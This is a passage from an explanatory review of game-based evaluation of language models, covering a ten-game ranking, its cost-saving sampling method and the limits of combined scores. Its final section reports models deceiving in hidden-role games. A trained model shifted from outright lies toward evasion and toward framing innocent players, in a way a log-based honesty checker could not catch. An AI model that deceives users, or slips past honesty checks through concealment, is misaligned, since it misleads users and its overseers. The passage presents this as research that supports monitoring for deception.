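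Training on a wider range of games may help. *GameSmith* (2026) compares a model trained on computer-generated games with one trained on the three games from *SPIRAL*. On new variants, the model trained on generated games won 42.5% of its series, and the other won 33.5% against the same opponent. However, the model trained on generated games was already the better player at the imitation-learning stage, before any self-play.

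Once companies train models on a game, a high score is also weaker evidence of other abilities, though it still shows that a model plays the game well. After training, even Qwen3-1.7B had about the same rating as GPT-4o over 17 social games (1056 and 1066). Its training wouldn't have given it GPT-4o's general knowledge, so its rating would be a misleading guide to that knowledge. Evaluators could keep some games secret and test models against opponents that the models didn't face in training.

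### One ranking for ten games

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extends Game Arena to a suite of ten games and combines the results into one ranking of 39 models. Five are board games without hidden information: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. The others are poker, Dark Hex (a board game in which players can't see each other's moves), bargaining, and two team games. The suite does not include Werewolf.

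Playing the full number of games for every pair that met would have taken 384,200 games and cost about $3.8 million. The researchers saved money by playing fewer games between models whose order was already clear. For each pair, a program estimated its confidence, q, that it knew which model was better. If q was 95% or less, the target number of games, T, stayed the same. Above 95%, it fell to

(1 − x³) × T, where x = (q − 0.95) / 0.05

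At 98% confidence, for example, a target of 100 games drops to 78. The models played 147,015 games in all, 61.7% fewer than the full number.

A counting error, which Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge, slightly inflates that saving. In the team games, two copies of one model play two copies of another. The program counted each game as four results, one for each pair of opponents, and so overstated the statistical confidence. Four times as much data would halve the uncertainty, so a true confidence of 90% would appear as about 99.5%, and a target of 20 games would be met after five. The saving in the other eight games, which the error did not affect, was 61.9%. Even if every pair in the team games had needed the full number, the overall saving would be 53.3%.

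Playing fewer games is useful only if the ranking stays accurate. The researchers checked this by replaying their method on the recorded results of a complete chess tournament between 18 models. The method used 1,462 of the 6,120 games and found the same top five every time. The researchers have not made the same check with real results from the other nine games.

In the combined ranking, each game has the same total weight. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) and GPT-6 Astra (313).

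There are good reasons to publish a single number. Carbon came first in six of the nine games it played and second in two, so its overall lead doesn't come from one speciality. When the researchers removed each game in turn and tried six other ways of combining the results, the same four models stayed at the top in all but one case. A combined rating is also less sensitive to a lucky result in one game, and it gives people with no particular use in mind a simple way to follow progress.

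But the combined ranking doesn't show differences that matter for particular uses. Carbon came last of 39 models at Dots and Boxes, 907 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5 was eighth overall but 30th in bargaining. On average, two models are 92 points apart in the combined ranking but 235 points apart in a single game.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same combined rating in an earlier version of the ranking, 247 and 243. In direct matches at the four board games other than chess, Opus 5 won 54 games, drew one and lost 13, but it lost all eight of their chess games. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better at poker and bargaining. Anyone using chess to predict the other board game results would have chosen the wrong model.

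The choice of games affects the ranking too. Half the games are board games without hidden information, so weighting every game equally favours models that are good at such games. The top three models also have no poker results, because the poker data end in early October. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tenth overall, came second to last at poker, so a high place in the other games doesn't guarantee a good poker result.

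The harness also affects ratings. Claude Opus 4.6's rating rose by 101 points between two versions of the ranking, after the researchers retested it with updated software, while models they had not retested moved by at most 27 points. The combined ranking is a reasonable summary of progress in this suite, but for a specific task, the results from the most similar games are a better guide.

### Lying in games and elsewhere

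Results from hidden-role games are especially easy to misread, because the rules allow lying and every player knows it. A model that lies well as a Werewolf has shown that it can deceive, but not that it would deceive a user who asks for honest advice, just as people who bluff at cards can be honest at work. A model that lies badly in the game may still be willing to deceive users but lack the skill.

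Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues see this separation from real life as an advantage. They describe Werewolf as a safe place to test how well a model manipulates others and resists manipulation. The program stores every player's role, and researchers can repeat the test thousands of times. A company could learn that a new model is good at deceiving people before releasing it.

The concern is greater when researchers reward a model for winning such games. He and colleagues warn that hidden-role games reward deception. They used AI-LieDar to examine how their trained model behaved outside these games. In AI-LieDar's conversations, the model has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product. The table shows the results for 290 conversations at each stage.

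| Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partly deceptive | Lied outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 rounds | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 rounds | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Training on these games halved the model's outright lying, but learning from results mostly replaced those lies with evasion and concealment. The share of truthful conversations did not rise after the imitation stage.

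The model's play changed in a similar way. Between the imitation stage and round 240, the share of its hidden-side speeches that included a statement it knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%, while the share that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. A checker that compares players' claims with the game log, like the one Yuan and colleagues built for their spaceship game, can disprove false statements about events but not suspicions. It could therefore rate the model as more honest while the model was still deceiving people.

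This is limited evidence about whether deceit spreads from games to other settings. It comes from one small model, and another language model both played the human and judged the conversations. The small model already lied outright in 62% of conversations before it had trained on any of these games. Still, the results support He and colleagues' advice to monitor deception inside and outside the games during this kind of training.

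Developers could also try rewarding only the majority side, whose improvement carried over better to a new opponent. That might teach a model to share evidence and coordinate without rewarding it for framing innocent players. This approach would need its own test, because majority players also have to hide information, such as the location in Spyfall.
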